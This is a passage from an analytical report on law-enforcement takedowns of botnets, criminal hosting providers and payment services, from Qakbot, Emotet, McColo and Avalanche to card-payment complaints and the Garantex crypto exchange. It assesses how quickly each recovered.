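Qakbot started in 2007 as a banking trojan. By 2023 its operators were selling access to infected computers to other criminals. The FBI listed Conti, ProLock, Egregor, REvil, MegaCortex and Black Basta as ransomware groups that had used Qakbot.

Qakbot, like Emotet, had several levels of servers. Black Lotus Labs, the research group of the network company Lumen, found that Qakbot's operators kept turning infected computers into command servers, which gave them a steady supply of replacements. Those servers connected to a second level of rented machines, often beyond the reach of police outside Russia. Seizing these infected computers one by one would have achieved little.

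The FBI instead gained access to much of the infrastructure, including computers that Qakbot's administrators used. In its *Application for Warrant by Telephone Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2703* (2023), dated 23 August, it then sought complete copies of particular servers and their memory from four hosting providers, along with login records and payment details. A provider would have ten days to deliver them and could not tell its customer, normally for up to a year. If copying a server might interrupt its service, the FBI asked the provider to coordinate with its agents first. An unexpected outage could have alerted the administrators two days before the takedown.

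Those warrants covered evidence. Investigators obtained separate court approval to send commands to the infected computers, according to Krebs on Security (2023). Starting on 25 August, they redirected Qakbot's traffic through servers that the FBI controlled. Those servers instructed infected computers to download a program that uninstalled Qakbot and disconnected them from the botnet. Police also seized more than 50 servers, 22 of them in the Netherlands according to NL Times' *International operation dismantles Qakbot malware, 22 servers seized in the Netherlands* (2023).

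The US Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* announced the operation on 29 August, along with the seizure of about 8.6 million dollars in cryptocurrency. A fuller version of the announcement, released under the same title by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California, said that between October 2021 and April 2023 Qakbot's administrators had received fees connected with about 58 million dollars in ransoms paid by victims. The administrators' share would have been smaller than that total.

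In the announcement, the Justice Department also said the FBI had identified more than 700,000 computers that appeared to have been infected, including over 200,000 in the United States. The FBI's warrant application put this more firmly, describing roughly the same numbers as active infections in June 2023. Krebs on Security reported that the operation removed Qakbot from "tens of thousands" of computers, so 700,000 is a poor estimate of how many the uninstaller had cleaned by the time of the announcement.

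Qakbot's uninstaller removed the malware immediately, whereas Emotet had stayed on infected computers for three months. Quick removal is safer if the criminals might regain a server. But it left investigators with no program still reporting from each computer, so they had to find and warn victims using records they had already collected. They recovered more than 6.5 million stolen passwords and other credentials and shared them with Have I Been Pwned, a website where people can check whether their details have leaked, and with a similar Dutch police site. CISA, Microsoft and the non-profit Shadowserver also helped to notify victims.

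Like the Emotet file, the uninstaller did not remove other groups' malware. The six ransomware groups lost a way into new victims' computers. Black Basta probably had the most to lose, since researchers had recently linked it closely to Qakbot. The Justice Department published no measurement of the damage to any of the groups, which would have been hard to produce only four days after the operation began.

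### Why Trickbot survived and CryptoLocker stopped

In October 2020, Microsoft used trademark law to disrupt Trickbot's servers, and the US military's Cyber Command attacked the botnet at around the same time. Neither action dismantled it, and the security company Arete estimated that the operators rebuilt their infrastructure and restarted in about four weeks.

Arete attributed the quick recovery partly to a fallback channel that let Trickbot look up new servers through a naming system police could not take over. Haas also attributed Trickbot's survival to its backup arrangements and noted that Emotet had none. A planner would expect this difference from a dependency table, since Emotet's infected computers had no other route to their operators once police controlled the main servers and changed the list.

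Two cases are too few to show that the fallback decided the outcome. Police had also spent months inside Emotet's servers before acting, and they took its backups. Still, the fallback is the best-documented reason for Trickbot's quick return.

The 2014 operation against GameOver Zeus targeted a banking trojan that also delivered CryptoLocker, an early and very profitable form of ransomware. Infected computers could pass orders among themselves, so investigators had to disrupt that network and redirect the computers to substitute servers under a court order. CryptoLocker also stopped, and at first glance the loss of its delivery system seems to explain why.

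But the authorities had also seized CryptoLocker's own command servers, which the Justice Department described as a separate action. CryptoLocker had to get an encryption key from a server before it could lock a victim's files, so without a server even a newly installed copy was harmless. Taking down GameOver Zeus cut off its deliveries of CryptoLocker, and seizing the servers disabled copies that were already installed or arrived by another route. The case is therefore weak evidence that removing a loader will stop its customers, and better evidence for taking the customer's servers at the same time.

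The authorities did not do this to Trickbot in 2021. They had attacked it three months before they took down Emotet, but it had recovered by then.

### How Emotet came back

Soon after the January 2021 operation, Haas predicted that Emotet would probably return within the year. Its operators had no fallback channel, but they could use their close relationship with the people behind Trickbot and other malware to regain access to large numbers of infected computers.

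In November 2021, researchers at Cryptolaemus, G Data and Advanced Intel reported that criminals were using Trickbot to install Emotet, according to Security Affairs. Haas had correctly predicted both the timing and the route. Previously, Emotet had been used to install Trickbot.

The police update could not stop the versions of Emotet that arrived through Trickbot, because they were new installations. The update had changed the server list and keys in existing copies, which the April routine later removed. The operators could rebuild the botnet without reconnecting to any of the computers they had lost. They needed a working program, new servers and a partner with infected computers.

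By March 2022, Black Lotus Labs had found that Tier 1 servers in the new botnet stayed active for an average of 29 days, compared with 38 days for the old one in 2019. The researchers thought the figure might change as the botnet became established. They also saw no sign that some infected devices were relaying traffic for the rest, as they had in the old botnet. Such devices had once made up as much as 80 per cent of the Emotet command servers that the researchers reported.

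Those relays were also the only Emotet servers that appeared to communicate with other malware families. They are the closest thing in these accounts to a component Emotet may have shared with its customers. But communication does not prove that another family depended on the relays, and Trickbot evidently kept working without them in 2021.

It isn't clear whether seizing the backups delayed Emotet's return. The gap of almost ten months was much longer than Trickbot's four weeks, as one would expect if rebuilding had become harder. But Emotet's operators had often stopped sending spam for weeks or months while they improved the malware, and Haas had expected them to withdraw for at least a few months in any case.

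Qakbot returned sooner. In December 2023, less than four months after the takedown, Microsoft's researchers noticed a small email campaign that delivered a new version to the hotel industry. The Justice Department had declined to say whether police had arrested or questioned any suspects. Court records on Emotet also suggest that criminals who escape arrest can sometimes rebuild after police seize their servers, as the American television station KTVZ observed in its report on them. Qakbot's new campaign spread by email, as it usually had, so it isn't evidence that another malware family helped it return.

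Emotet's return suggests that a dependency table can easily miss partners that could install the malware again. A planner who listed only Emotet's servers and fallback channels would conclude that nothing remained after January 2021. The partners matter only after a takedown, and they would need their own column, separate from the routes for sending orders, because an infected computer can't use them to reconnect.

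A simple example shows how much a partner can change the odds. Suppose a strike has a 0.8 chance of stopping a family, and a working partner has a 0.5 chance of restoring it within a year. Nothing else can bring it back. If police strike only that family, its chance of still being down a year later is

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

Now suppose police strike the partner at the same time, also with a 0.8 chance of success, and that the two results are independent. If the partner stops, it can't help. If it survives, it again has a 0.5 chance of restoring the first family. The first family's chance of staying down is now

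0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.72.

Striking both families works better only because it removes a partner that could help the first one recover. The strike on the first family is no more effective than before, and the two families need not share any servers. If the first family had three equally capable partners, striking only one of them would help much less.

The attack on Trickbot came three months before the one on Emotet, but Trickbot recovered in about four weeks. To stop it from helping Emotet return, police would have had to keep Trickbot down while Emotet's operators were looking for a way back. Even that might still have failed, because Emotet could have turned to another partner or spread again by email. Police later struck Trickbot together with several other families in the 2024 round of Endgame, as heise online's *Operation Endgame* reported.

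## Removing a shared host: McColo and Avalanche

Police took down Emotet and Qakbot separately, because each had its own command servers. McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, hosted command servers for several botnets. On 11 November 2008, two network operators cut McColo off from the internet, and the botnets all lost those servers.

Researchers had complained about McColo for years. One said in Computerworld's *Hosting firm shutdown forces botnets to relocate* that the company rarely did more than change the address of a single domain. Then a Washington Post reporter showed evidence about McColo's customers to its two connectivity providers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, and both withdrew their service. Clayton (2009) writes in *How much did shutting down McColo help?* that six major botnets lost contact with their infected computers.

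The botnets that used McColo included Srizbi, Rustock, Mega-D and Pushdo, according to ITPro's *Worldwide spam spewing server taken down*. Srizbi was the largest. *The Rise and Fall of Reactor Mailer* (Stern, 2009), a study for the email security company IronPort, estimated that it sent 60 per cent of the world's spam at its peak. ITPro reports that three of the botnets almost completely stopped sending spam. They were probably Srizbi, Mega-D and Rustock, the three that eWeek's *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover* lists as having command servers at McColo. Pushdo may have had more of its servers elsewhere.

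The disconnection is a useful natural experiment because the two network operators removed only the host, without arresting anyone or cleaning any infected computers. McColo also came back online for a few hours on Saturday 15 November, when a reseller connected it to the European network Telia. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* reports that McColo's botnets sent spam again until Telia cancelled the connection. Because spam resumed when the host returned, the earlier fall was almost certainly not a coincidence.

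### How far spam fell

Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists of spam senders, found reports of a fall in spam ranging from 5 to 90 per cent. Some of the better documented estimates were closer together:

| Who counted | Reported fall | What they compared or counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshal | 80% | Spam since the beginning of November | ITPro |
| Marshal8e6 | 70% | Overall spam volume | eWeek |
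| IronPort | About two thirds | Spam reaching a set of trap addresses | Stern |
| Spamhaus | About 60% | Raw attempts to deliver spam | Spamhaus |
| IronPort | About 58% | Thursday's volume against Monday's | Computerworld |
| Several companies | 35–50% | Inbound attempts to send mail | ITPro |

The starting date explains some of the variation, because spam volumes had changed hugely from day to day. Clayton's study shows that where in the filtering process people counted spam also mattered.

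He examined seven weeks of incoming email at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. The provider first rejected messages on simple grounds, such as a sender's address being on a blocklist, and passed the rest to a content filter, which took more resources to run. For a few customers, it also rejected mail to nonexistent addresses. That rule had blocked as many as 900,000 messages on some days, but only about 50,000 a day after McColo's disconnection. Rejections of mail from blocklisted senders also fell by a larger proportion than total spam.

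McColo's botnets had evidently been sending a lot of the spam that was easiest to block. To see how this affects the estimates, suppose a provider receives 100 spam messages a minute, 70 of them from McColo's botnets. Its blocklist stops 90 per cent of those 70 and 40 per cent of the other 30, which is 63 + 12 = 75 messages. The remaining 25 reach the content filter.

When the botnets stop, 30 messages arrive, of which the blocklist catches 12 and 18 reach the filter. The total number of messages arriving falls from 100 to 30, or 70 per cent, but the number getting past the blocklist falls only from 25 to 18, or 28 per cent. Spamhaus gave the same explanation for the lowest estimates.

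The results for Clayton's provider as a whole were less clear. The early filtering stages removed between 32 and 56 per cent of the spam before the disconnection, depending on the day, and a steadier 43 per cent afterwards. If total spam fell by 60 per cent, the amount reaching the content filter, the last stage, fell by 48 per cent compared with a day when the early stages removed 56 per cent, and by 66 per cent compared with a day when they removed 32 per cent. Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009) summarised the study as showing a much smaller reduction at the last stage, but that depends on which earlier days we use for comparison.

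Raw delivery attempts are the better measure of the takedown's effect because they show how much spam the botnets were still sending. Counts taken after filtering are more useful for estimating how much spam reached people's inboxes.

### How the four botnets recovered

Srizbi's operators ran a paid spam service from at least 25 servers at McColo. Stern writes that they made a critical error by keeping all their command servers in one building. According to Computerwoche's *Hosting firm takedown bags 500,000 bots*, another researcher, Joe Stewart, described Srizbi as a collection of smaller botnets and said that McColo did not host all of its servers. But if Srizbi was among the botnets that nearly stopped, most of its capacity must have depended on McColo.

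It also had a fallback channel. Infected computers that couldn't reach McColo tried domain names that the malware generated by a formula, with a new set every three days. The security company FireEye worked out the formula and registered a couple of hundred names before the operators could. Its chief security content officer told Keizer (2008), in *Massive botnet returns from the dead, starts spamming*, that it stopped because it could no longer afford to register more. The operators registered the five names in the next set, and late on 25 November infected computers began connecting to new servers in Estonia.

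FireEye had to register every usable name in every set to keep the operators out, while the operators needed only one. Suppose FireEye had a 0.95 chance of success with each three-day set, independent of the other sets. Its chance of keeping the operators out for a month (ten sets) would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

The operators had control for about 13 hours. Some 100,000 computers could have connected in that time, although The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection* (2008) notes that many were probably switched off. Those that connected received a new version of the malware, with the Estonian servers' addresses built in, and orders to send Russian-language spam. Then the Estonian servers also went offline, leaving one server in Frankfurt.

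Srizbi had not really recovered by early December, but by early February 2009 it was again sending 60 per cent of the world's spam, according to Stern. Microsoft then added Srizbi to its malware removal tool, which cleaned nearly all the infected computers within weeks. Stern saw no sign that the operators tried to save the rest.

Rustock's operators recovered sooner because they used McColo's brief reconnection. In those few hours they directed thousands of infected computers to a new server in Russia, according to Dark Reading's *FireEye IDs 450,000-Plus Srizbi Bots*. But Hines (2008) reported in *Mega-D Botnet on the Comeback* that Rustock had gone quiet again by early December.

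Mega-D recovered most strongly that month. Its operators set up new command servers and substantially altered the malware. Hines reports that Mega-D sent up to 48 per cent of the spam caught in Marshal8e6's traps, when total spam was about 40 per cent of its September level. Mega-D's spam was therefore equivalent to as much as 19 per cent of September's total. Total spam had doubled since the last week of November, from about 20 to 40 per cent of the September level, so Mega-D alone could account for nearly all of the increase.

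The new Mega-D also used spam templates that the researchers had seen in Rustock. They thought its operators might have copied a rival, or that the same people might run both botnets, in which case the two recoveries were not independent.

Accounts of the disconnection give few details about how Pushdo recovered. It still had 30 command servers in August 2010, when researchers led an effort to take down 20 of them, according to eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns*. Mega-D also survived the disconnection, and FireEye coordinated a separate takedown of it in November 2009.

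All four botnets lost servers on the same day but recovered at different speeds, as expected from the earlier joint-loss formula for lineages with a shared host and separate fallbacks. Their order of recovery doesn't reliably show how well each was prepared, because FireEye's spending delayed Srizbi and Telia's reconnection of McColo helped Rustock's operators.

Investigators told Spamhaus that many of McColo's command servers had originally been at Atrivo, another American host that went offline shortly before McColo did. When McColo closed, some of the servers moved to hosts in Russia.

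On a mailing list for network operators, Kee Hinckley called the disconnection "more like a lost opportunity than a great success". He complained that defenders could have used the command servers to take the infected computers out of the botnets for good. Police later did something similar to Emotet, but that took months of preparation and an American warrant, while Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric could withdraw their own service without either.

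### Avalanche and its 800,000 domains

On 30 November 2016, police dismantled Avalanche, a hosting platform that criminals had rented for seven years to run malware and phishing attacks, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2016). Its customers' malware connected through domain names and addresses that kept changing, so blocking a few achieved little.

Europol and Interpol published the same counts for the operation. Interpol's *‘Avalanche’ network dismantled in international cyber operation* (2016) lists five arrests, 37 searches and 39 seized servers, with authorities from 30 countries taking part. Hosting companies took another 221 servers offline after receiving complaints. The authorities seized, blocked or sinkholed more than 800,000 domains.

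The US Department of Justice instead reported more than 50 servers taken offline and more than 40 countries involved. Its country total covers those that provided investigators and prosecutors, which may include some that did not take part on the day. Its server total probably leaves out most of the 221 servers.

Sources also differed on the number of malware families. Britain's National Crime Agency counted 20, Peters (2016) counted 17 major ones in *Avalanche Botnet Comes Tumbling Down In Largest-Ever Sinkholing Operation*, and SiliconANGLE reported at least 24 variants in *Global law enforcement agencies bring down Avalanche botnet network* (2016). The families included GozNym, Marcher, Matsnu and URLZone.

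These families lost their Avalanche domains together, but the programs stayed on the infected computers. A National Crime Agency officer quoted by Zeus News expected the criminals to try to rebuild and urged owners to clean their machines in the meantime. The non-profit Shadowserver ran sinkholes for the operation. In *Avalanche* (2016), it told network owners that it would label its reports of infected computers by malware family, so they could see which program to remove.

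The official counts cover the whole Avalanche platform, not each malware family, so they don't show, for example, whether GozNym or Marcher recovered, or which recovered faster. After McColo was taken offline, researchers could track each botnet through the spam it sent. Banking trojans leave no such public trace, so outsiders would have found Avalanche's customers harder to track.

The authorities also did far more about domain names than anyone had in the McColo case, where FireEye gave up after buying a few hundred. Avalanche's domains were spread across more than 60 top-level domains, such as .com or .de, and the authorities could get names blocked or redirected without buying them one at a time. A malware family whose only fallback was another Avalanche domain would have lost both routes on the same day. But the investigation took more than four years, whereas the reporter who prompted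 McColo's disconnection had gathered information for about four months.

### Disconnecting, seizing or sanctioning a host

A planner who has identified a shared host can ask its network suppliers to disconnect it, as happened to McColo. If they agree, this is fast and needs no court order, but it leaves the servers and customer records where they are. Spamhaus assumed that McColo's disconnection had "sidelined" any police investigations of its customers. Stern mentions an unconfirmed rumour that Srizbi's operators got their servers back from the building.

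Police can secure that evidence by seizing the servers, if they are in a country that will cooperate. In October 2026, Dutch police took dozens of machines belonging to the bulletproof host Virtualine from a data centre in Limburg. They obtained data on more than 3,000 customers, according to Cybernews' *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline*. The value of this data is uncertain. TechRadar's *FBI leads action to shut down Virtualine bulletproof service* points out that most such hosts don't ask for personal details, and that criminals hide them well.

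Governments can also sanction the host, which bans people and companies under their jurisdiction from doing business with it. They can do this even if the owners and servers are in Russia, but sanctions take the host offline only if its suppliers recognise it and refuse to serve it. The administrator of First VPN, a service that ransomware gangs used to hide their location, had bought infrastructure under false names from companies that might otherwise have turned him away, according to The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions First VPN Service and Malware Cryptor Seller Over Ransomware Support* (2026). Police had already dismantled First VPN in May 2026, two months before the American sanctions, so the sanctions could only make the service harder to rebuild.

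In 2025 the American government sanctioned Media Land, a host based in St Petersburg, and in July 2026 prosecutors indicted three people connected with it. An FBI official said at the time that they were "likely still shielding criminal activity" (Lyngaas, 2026, *US indicts Russians alleged to be at center of major cybercrime network*). The FBI was also watching for customers who moved to other hosts.

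Aeza, another sanctioned host, may have kept much of its network by using new names. In the Russian trade-press article *Семь бед — один ребрендинг*, Antipov (2026) reports that investigators found Aeza had grown from 6,400 to 137,000 internet addresses in four years. These figures don't show how much of the growth came after the sanctions.

### Stark Industries before and after the seizure

On 20 May 2025, the European Union sanctioned Stark Industries, a host that pro-Russian hackers used. Dutch investigators seized more than 800 servers almost exactly a year later. The Stark case is probably the most informative recent one, because researchers tracked the host's traffic between the sanctions and the seizure.

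Stark's owners reportedly learned of the sanctions from leaked documents about 12 days in advance. Tech Times' *Dutch FIOD Seizes 800 Servers of Bulletproof Hoster Powering Russian Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that they used the time to transfer the network to a new Dutch company, WorkTitans. The security company GreyNoise found that the malicious traffic moved from Stark's network to WorkTitans between August and November 2025 without significant interruption. Scanning patterns and attack traffic were nearly identical before and after the move.

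Stark's customers apparently did not have to find another host, because Stark moved the servers for them. Before the sanctions, Stark had two connections to the wider internet. The sanctions cut one but left the other, which the Dutch provider MIRhosting supplied, so Stark's network could stay online. McColo, by contrast, went offline because both of its providers withdrew within hours of each other.

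Pro-Russian attackers used the networks of WorkTitans and MIRhosting more heavily than any others to attack Danish government bodies in November 2025, during the week of Denmark's municipal elections, according to an investigation by the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant. MIRhosting said it had found no sign that anyone had used the services it controlled to influence the elections.

The Dutch investigators arrested two men on 18 May 2026, including MIRhosting's founder. They suspect the men of making resources available to a sanctioned company. According to Willkie (2026), a law firm's summary of the investigators' statement, the transfer took place shortly after the sanctions. The founder, Andrey Nesterenko, says the transfer took place before the sanctions and was not meant to evade them. Both men are presumed innocent.

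The seizure removed the machines, which the sanctions had not done. Tech Times predicted that the customers would move to other hosts within days. The GreyNoise measurements stop before the seizure, so they cannot show whether it worked better than the sanctions.

### Virtualine and the next company name

On 27 October 2026, American authorities announced the seizure of Virtualine's main domain, as part of the operation in which Dutch police took its servers. The domain was the company's own website. Customers' malware would not normally need it to reach a command server, so the Dutch seizure, which took hundreds of virtual servers offline, probably did more to interrupt the botnets.

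Virtualine promised customers that if police sent an official request about a server, it would move the server to an apparently unconnected shell company and restart it there, according to the US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026). A planner who counted each shell company as a separate host would therefore overestimate how many hosts had to fail independently.

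Within hours of the seizure, Virtualine posted an open letter on a second domain. Its author wrote that the company could rebrand and continue, perhaps in a day or less, according to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026). Parts of its network were still reachable, but the security company Silent Push found that few other networks still carried its routes, which usually means an operator is in serious trouble. Silent Push also counted 50 bulletproof hosts that had lost their network numbers in the previous 12 months, but a host can get a new number within days.

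The blockchain analysis company TRM Labs concluded that the operation had disrupted Virtualine but not shut it down, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *FBI Seizes Domain of Bulletproof Hosting Provider Virtualine* (2026). TRM estimated that Virtualine had received nearly a fifth of the illicit payments to the bulletproof hosts it tracked in 2026. Virtualine's share of botnets may be different, since much of the money came from a drug marketplace and from people who extort victims with intimate images.

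### Lawful customers on the same servers

Nesterenko argued that closing a legitimate Dutch hosting company would harm many innocent people without stopping cybercrime. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but planners do have to account for harm to bystanders. TechRadar notes that some people use hosts that resist official requests because those users live under heavy censorship or need to hide their identity. One physical machine can also carry many customers' virtual servers, and police who remove it take them all offline.

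Removing McColo probably posed a fairly small risk to bystanders. Stern found that all four address blocks McColo announced were linked to illicit activity, although that doesn't prove every customer was a criminal. The risk is greater when a criminal host rents space inside an ordinary company.

In such cases it may be possible to remove only the connection to the criminal host. MIRhosting supplied the only link that kept WorkTitans online, and later suspended it temporarily as a precaution. If MIRhosting had refused the connection in May 2025, Stark's relocated network would have needed another provider, and MIRhosting's other customers could have stayed online. Any lawful customers of WorkTitans would still have lost their service.

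## Removing shared payment services

Most spam is advertising, and its senders earn money only when somebody buys the advertised medicines, imitation watches or pirated software. In the years after McColo's disconnection, nearly all buyers paid by card, so each seller needed a bank that would accept the payments. A seller could replace a suspended domain name in minutes, but finding another bank often took weeks.

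### Following spam to the bank

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced this trade from the spam email to the payment. Over three months in 2010, the researchers collected nearly a billion web links from spam. Some of the links came from malware they ran on their own machines, including Rustock and Mega-D, two of the botnets that had lost servers at McColo. Their software followed the links as a shopper's browser would and grouped the shops it found by how similar their pages were.

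Most of the shops that sold medicines, imitation luxury goods or software belonged to 45 affiliate programmes. An affiliate programme provides the shops, takes the payments and arranges delivery. It pays independent advertisers, such as spammers, a commission for each sale they bring in.

A single sale could involve many suppliers. One pharmacy advertised by the Grum botnet that October had a Russian domain name, a name server in China, a web server in Brazil and a payment page in Turkey. The buyer's money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the tablets came from India.

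The researchers identified the banks by ordering goods themselves. They attempted 120 purchases, each with a new prepaid Visa card, and the card issuer gave them the transaction records. Banks authorised 76 of the payments, and only 13 banks acted for the sellers. Three of those 13 served the programmes behind more than 95 per cent of the spam for these goods. Azerigazbank, in Azerbaijan, alone accounted for over 60 per cent.

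Those percentages measure spam, not sales. Levchenko and colleagues weighted each programme by how often its links appeared in their collection, and assumed all its shops used the bank they had found through test purchases. A programme with many loyal customers and little spam would therefore count for less than its share of revenue.

Domain registration was also fairly concentrated, with almost 40 per cent of the advertised domains at one Russian registrar, NauNet. But about 900 other registrars were available, often charging less than a dollar for a name, and a virtual server at a bulletproof host could cost as little as 30 dollars a month. By contrast, the researchers found no payment company that would open an account for such a seller in less than five days.

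### Replacement time

Levchenko and colleagues judge an intervention by what the criminals pay for a replacement and what they fail to earn while they wait for it. With card payments there is a further loss. Banks that accept risky sellers commonly hold back 10 per cent of their revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines, and the seller may forfeit all of it if the bank closes the account. The total loss is roughly

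C + R × T + H,

where C is the price of the replacement, R is daily revenue, T is the number of days without a working service and H is the money held back.

Suppose a pharmacy takes in 10,000 dollars a day. If it replaces a server in an hour for 30 dollars, it loses about 450 dollars. If it needs 14 days to replace its bank account, it loses 140,000 dollars in sales, plus up to 180,000 dollars that the bank has held back over 180 days. The total is up to 320,000 dollars, about 700 times as much. The loss of profit would be smaller, because a pharmacy that sells nothing pays no commissions.

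T is close to zero if the seller already has a second account, which works much like a botnet's fallback channel. The pharmacy programme 33Drugs used four banks between July 2011 and January 2012. Keeping spare accounts costs money, and many sellers didn't have any. A planner therefore needs to know how long each seller would take to switch to another account, as well as how long a new one takes to open.

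Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months after their study. Many programmes still used the same bank, and those that had moved mostly chose another from the original group. Only one new bank appeared. This supports the idea that sellers had few alternatives, but sellers also had little reason to look for new banks, because hardly anyone was trying to close their accounts at the time.

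### What complaints did to the sellers

That changed in 2011, when Visa tightened its rules for online pharmacies and brand owners began to complain about individual shops. A brand owner would order one of its own products from a suspicious shop and send the evidence to the card network. The network then identified the seller's bank and told it to act or face fines.

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), including several researchers from the earlier study, measured the results in *Priceless*. Over two years, they placed 676 orders, 429 of which succeeded, with 40 programmes and obtained details of about 170 complaints. In all but a few cases, the seller stopped using the account within 30 days of the complaint.

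The researchers also checked what happened to their next orders after an account had gone out of use:

| Result of later orders | Accounts with no complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Next payment went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Next payment went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks. They had little effect on the share of sellers from whom the researchers could no longer buy, and some of those sellers may have still been trading but recognised the researchers as test buyers.

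Among software sellers, accounts with complaints closed more often than those without, but this was not true of pharmacies. No later order succeeded for 6 of the 16 software accounts with complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 without. For pharmacies, the figures were 4 of 32 and 26 of 141.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. One software manufacturer pursued every programme in its trade, then complained again whenever a programme found a new bank. In late November 2011 the programme OEMPay told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A forum member soon wrote that all the software programmes had closed, but two had kept their banks. A financial crisis also hit one of the trade's Latvian banks that month, so the complaints may not explain every closure.

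Persistence matters because each time an account is closed, the shop can't take payments until the seller replaces it. If each account lasts 30 days and takes 14 days to replace, the shop can take payments for 30 days in every 44, or 68 per cent of the time. If complaints close each account after a week, that falls to 7 days in every 21, or a third of the time. Banks may also stop wanting a customer who brings a new complaint every month.

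PharmCash, a pharmacy programme, faced less pressure and kept operating. After complaints led to the closure of its accounts at a bank in Mauritius and another in Georgia, it opened a new account at each. It lost those too and moved to two banks in China. McCoy and colleagues estimate that a forced move could cost a seller more than a million dollars in withheld revenue, though they did not see a bank keep such a sum.

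In February 2011, six pharmacy programmes moved together from Azerigazbank to Bank Standard, also in Azerbaijan, and some months later they moved together again. The researchers suspect that one payment company handled all six. A planner who listed only the programmes' merchant accounts would have missed that company, and complaints that closed one account at a time might have left it in business.

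### How the sellers adapted

Sellers tried to keep test buyers out. Fourteen pharmacy programmes telephoned customers to confirm their orders, and a few asked for scans of identity documents or bank cards. Real customers disliked these checks, and one advertiser complained that only about 10 per cent of his orders were going through.

Two programmes that sold software defended themselves more easily, by dropping the products of the company that had complained and continuing to sell other brands. Only a brand's owner could complain about sales of that brand, so their banks kept them as customers.

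Other sellers disguised their business. Close to 90 per cent of pharmacy payments carried the correct category code in 2010, but by the last two months of the study nearly 70 per cent carried a false one, such as the code for a grocery. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Many banks close such accounts as soon as they find out, without waiting for a complaint.

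A few programmes switched to Western Union, electronic cheques, PayPal or Bitcoin. According to all the accounts McCoy and colleagues heard, the software sellers who tried PayPal and Bitcoin had no success with them. Shoppers could go to another website that still took cards.

*Priceless* measured the effect on shops, not botnets. A spammer whose affiliate programme for software had closed could use the same infected computers to advertise medicines the next day. To reduce spam overall, defenders would have needed to pressure every trade that paid for it.

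### Garantex and the move to cryptocurrency

Ransomware victims cannot go to another seller, so they are more likely than a pharmacy's customers to accept an unfamiliar way of paying. Cryptocurrency payments also don't go through a merchant bank that could refuse them. But gangs still have to convert the proceeds into ordinary money, and many have relied on the same exchanges to do so.

One shared payment service was Garantex, a crypto exchange founded in Estonia in 2019 and run from Moscow. American officials say it received millions from the ransomware operations Conti, LockBit, Black Basta and Ryuk, according to Digital Money Box's *US Sanctions Russia's Crypto Exchange, Executives Over $100 Million in Illicit Transactions*. Conti and Black Basta had reached victims through Qakbot, and Ryuk through Emotet, but all three used Garantex.

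The United States sanctioned the cryptocurrency exchange Garantex in April 2022, but it kept operating for almost three years. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Garantex Cryptocurrency Exchange Disrupted in International Operation*, it changed its wallet addresses every day so that American exchanges would not recognise them. On 6 March 2025, American agents seized three of its domains, and German and Finnish police seized its servers.

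The American authorities also froze more than 26 million dollars. CyberScoop reports that Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin (a cryptocurrency designed to hold a fixed value, here one dollar), froze about 27 million dollars in Garantex's wallets. The two figures probably cover much of the same money. Garantex then suspended all services, including withdrawals (The Hacker News, 2025).

The Justice Department says Garantex had processed at least $96 billion since April 2019, or about $45 million a day. The frozen funds were worth less than that daily average, but freezing them could still stop withdrawals because an exchange needs money on hand to pay its customers.

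Garantex's managers already had a successor ready. Grinex had been set up in Kyrgyzstan in December 2024, and Telegram channels linked to Garantex began sending customers there soon after the takedown, according to CryptoPotato's *Garantex Successor Grinex Collapses Days After Coordinated Wallet Exploit*. TRM Labs found that Garantex's wallets had started moving funds into A7A5, a stablecoin tied to the rouble, in January 2025. Former customers whose balances were frozen received equal credits in A7A5, which they could redeem on Grinex, so the freeze gave them a reason to move there.

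Global Ledger, another company that traces cryptocurrency, calculated that Grinex processed 16.54 billion dollars between March 2025 and April 2026. Of this, 9.25 billion came after the United States sanctioned Grinex in August 2025. That is roughly 1.4 billion a month before the sanctions and 1.2 billion afterwards. Garantex had averaged about 1.4 billion a month over its lifetime, but the comparison is unreliable because Global Ledger adds deposits to withdrawals, which can count the same money twice, and because Garantex may have been much busier than average towards the end.

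Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, said in Ukrinform's *Vlasiuk* that a significant number of customers had moved to the exchange Aifory, and that Rapira had become one of the main alternatives. He did not give numbers for either exchange. Britain sanctioned both in May 2026. According to an analysis cited by The Hacker News (2026), Rapira had exchanged more than 72 million dollars directly with Grinex, so customers who moved to Rapira had not necessarily left Garantex's network.

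Grinex suspended operations in April 2026 after a thief took more than a billion roubles, or about 13.7 million dollars. The exchange blamed Western intelligence services, citing the scale and methods of the attack. The theft was about half the size of the 2025 freeze, but it closed an exchange that had kept operating through eight months of American sanctions. Customers could still turn to other services that had grown out of Garantex. The Insider's *Sanctioned Russia-linked crypto exchange Grinex says over $10 million stolen in cyberattack* lists Exved, MKAN Coin and Indefiti among them.

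The findings of the card studies therefore apply only partly to cryptocurrency. Criminals who use it may still rely on the same few services, but the operators of those services can open a replacement before anyone closes the original. Visa could threaten every bank in its network, whereas Tether can freeze its own coin but has no control over other coins, such as A7A5.

### Fines, sanctions and identity checks

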